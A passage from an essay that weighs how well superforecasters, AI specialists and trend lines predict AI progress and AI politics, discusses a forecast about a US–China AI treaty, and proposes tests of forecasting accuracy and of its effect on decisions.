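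Forecasters and their methods may also be poorly suited to questions about advanced AI. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, argued that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Good Judgment quotes its own Warren Hatch as saying that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data is sparse and conditions are changing. Good Judgment has an interest in this claim because it sells human forecasts, but the transition to advanced AI does fit those conditions well.

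*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) gives a more troubling explanation. Some people did predict AI's technical progress, mainly by taking steady trends seriously even when the conclusions sounded like science fiction. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, AI agents, and the rough size of the largest training run in 2024. But he also expected a big surge in AI propaganda, separate internets for different ideologies, and AI that shifted people's political views, which mostly didn't happen. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another.

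Nardo concludes that these forecasters' advantage is running out, because politics, economics and culture will increasingly decide how the transition to advanced AI goes. Trend lines don't show how voters will react to an accident or whether the US and China will negotiate.

All the political misses on Nardo's list were predictions of dramatic change that did not happen, so a forecaster who assumed little would change would have been right each time. The caution that made superforecasters do so badly on AI benchmarks could therefore be an advantage on AI politics. An institution might do best to use trend lines to forecast benchmarks and superforecasters, or their machine equivalents, to forecast politics. This is only a hypothesis, because it rests on two scenarios that share an author. Assuming little change would also fail badly once politics did start to change, which Nardo thinks happened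 in mid-2026.

We can't use people's accuracy on short-term questions to decide whose warnings about long-term risks to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the long-term risks to humanity.

### An unwelcome forecast about a treaty

Alexander hopes forecasts could influence AI policy quickly, because the people most involved in AI safety are unusually willing to take them seriously. He himself refused to defer to the 1% and 2.2% forecasts for a US–China treaty on AI, which is a small test of that willingness.

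One of his reasons, the AI specialists' better record, is weaker than it looks. They earned that record mostly by forecasting technical progress, but a treaty depends on politics, which Nardo says they have forecast badly.

Deferring completely would also have been a mistake. The question that Astral Codex Ten describes covered only a treaty enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, so a treaty that relied on human inspectors would not have counted. A donor also needs to know how much the campaign would raise the chance of success, which neither number shows.

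Alexander could have moved his estimate partway toward the AI forecasts. Suppose he had put the chance at 10%, and thought it equally likely that the AI forecasts of about 1% were right or that they contained no useful information. His estimate should then have fallen to about 5.5%, which would have been a reason for a movement that had put most of its money into the treaty to reconsider the alternatives.

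He deserves credit for publishing the episode, and one person's reaction proves little about a movement. But the reaction fits Finnveden's point that people welcome a method until its results contradict what they believe.

### Whether forecasts would help the reckless

An AI company could use better forecasts to move faster. Suppose it runs 100 experiments a month, of which ten succeed. If a forecaster let it skip the 50 least promising and lose only one success, the company would get nine successes with half the computing power.

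One reply to the concern that better forecasting could make the transition more dangerous is that this would require a company to become much wiser about building AI while learning nothing about its dangers, which also threaten the company. Regulators, rivals and the public, who might restrain the company, would also have to learn nothing about those dangers. Researchers could also use the forecasting tools to judge whether improving them further would do harm, and stop if it would.

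This reply is only partly convincing. A company learns within weeks whether an experiment worked, but may never learn whether its forecast of a catastrophe was right, so its tools will tend to get good at choosing experiments before they get good at judging danger. The company may also have better models than its regulator. Even a company that fully understood the risk might keep going, as the two rivals in the earlier example did. If careful researchers promised to stop improving the tools, their promise would not bind anyone else.

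Finnveden suspects, without being confident, that it would be good for AI to improve faster at understanding the world than at building new technology. That is a reason to fund forecasts about accidents, treaties and public policy, and to let companies fund the tools for choosing experiments, since they profit from those tools. It is also a reason to give regulators forecasts as good as the companies' own.

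### What would settle it

Researchers could ask AI specialists, superforecasters and the best machine forecasters the same few hundred questions about AI, covering benchmark scores, company decisions and new laws. They would compare the answers with two baselines, one that extends each trend and one that assumes nothing changes. If Nardo is right, extending the trend should work well for benchmarks, and no forecaster should do much better than the no-change baseline on laws. If events to which a system gave a 5% probability happened 15% of the time, researchers would need about 60 unrelated questions for an 80% chance of detecting the error. Benchmark scores rise together, though, so questions about them are related, and the full set would have to cover several years.

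Past-casting could give an earlier answer. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 2020, ask it to forecast AI progress up to 2026, and see whether Todd's corrections improve its forecasts. Because they would already know that progress was fast, they should also test the corrections on technologies that disappointed, such as carbon capture, to check that the corrections don't just make the model more optimistic.

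To test whether forecasts change decisions, AI companies, regulators, donors and intelligence agencies could keep dated records of their plans and thresholds. An outside body would then count how often they revised these in response to a forecast, especially an unwelcome one. Companies should report decisions about research separately from decisions about safety. If forecasts often changed which experiments a company ran but never delayed a release, the forecasts would be speeding up the transition without making it safer.
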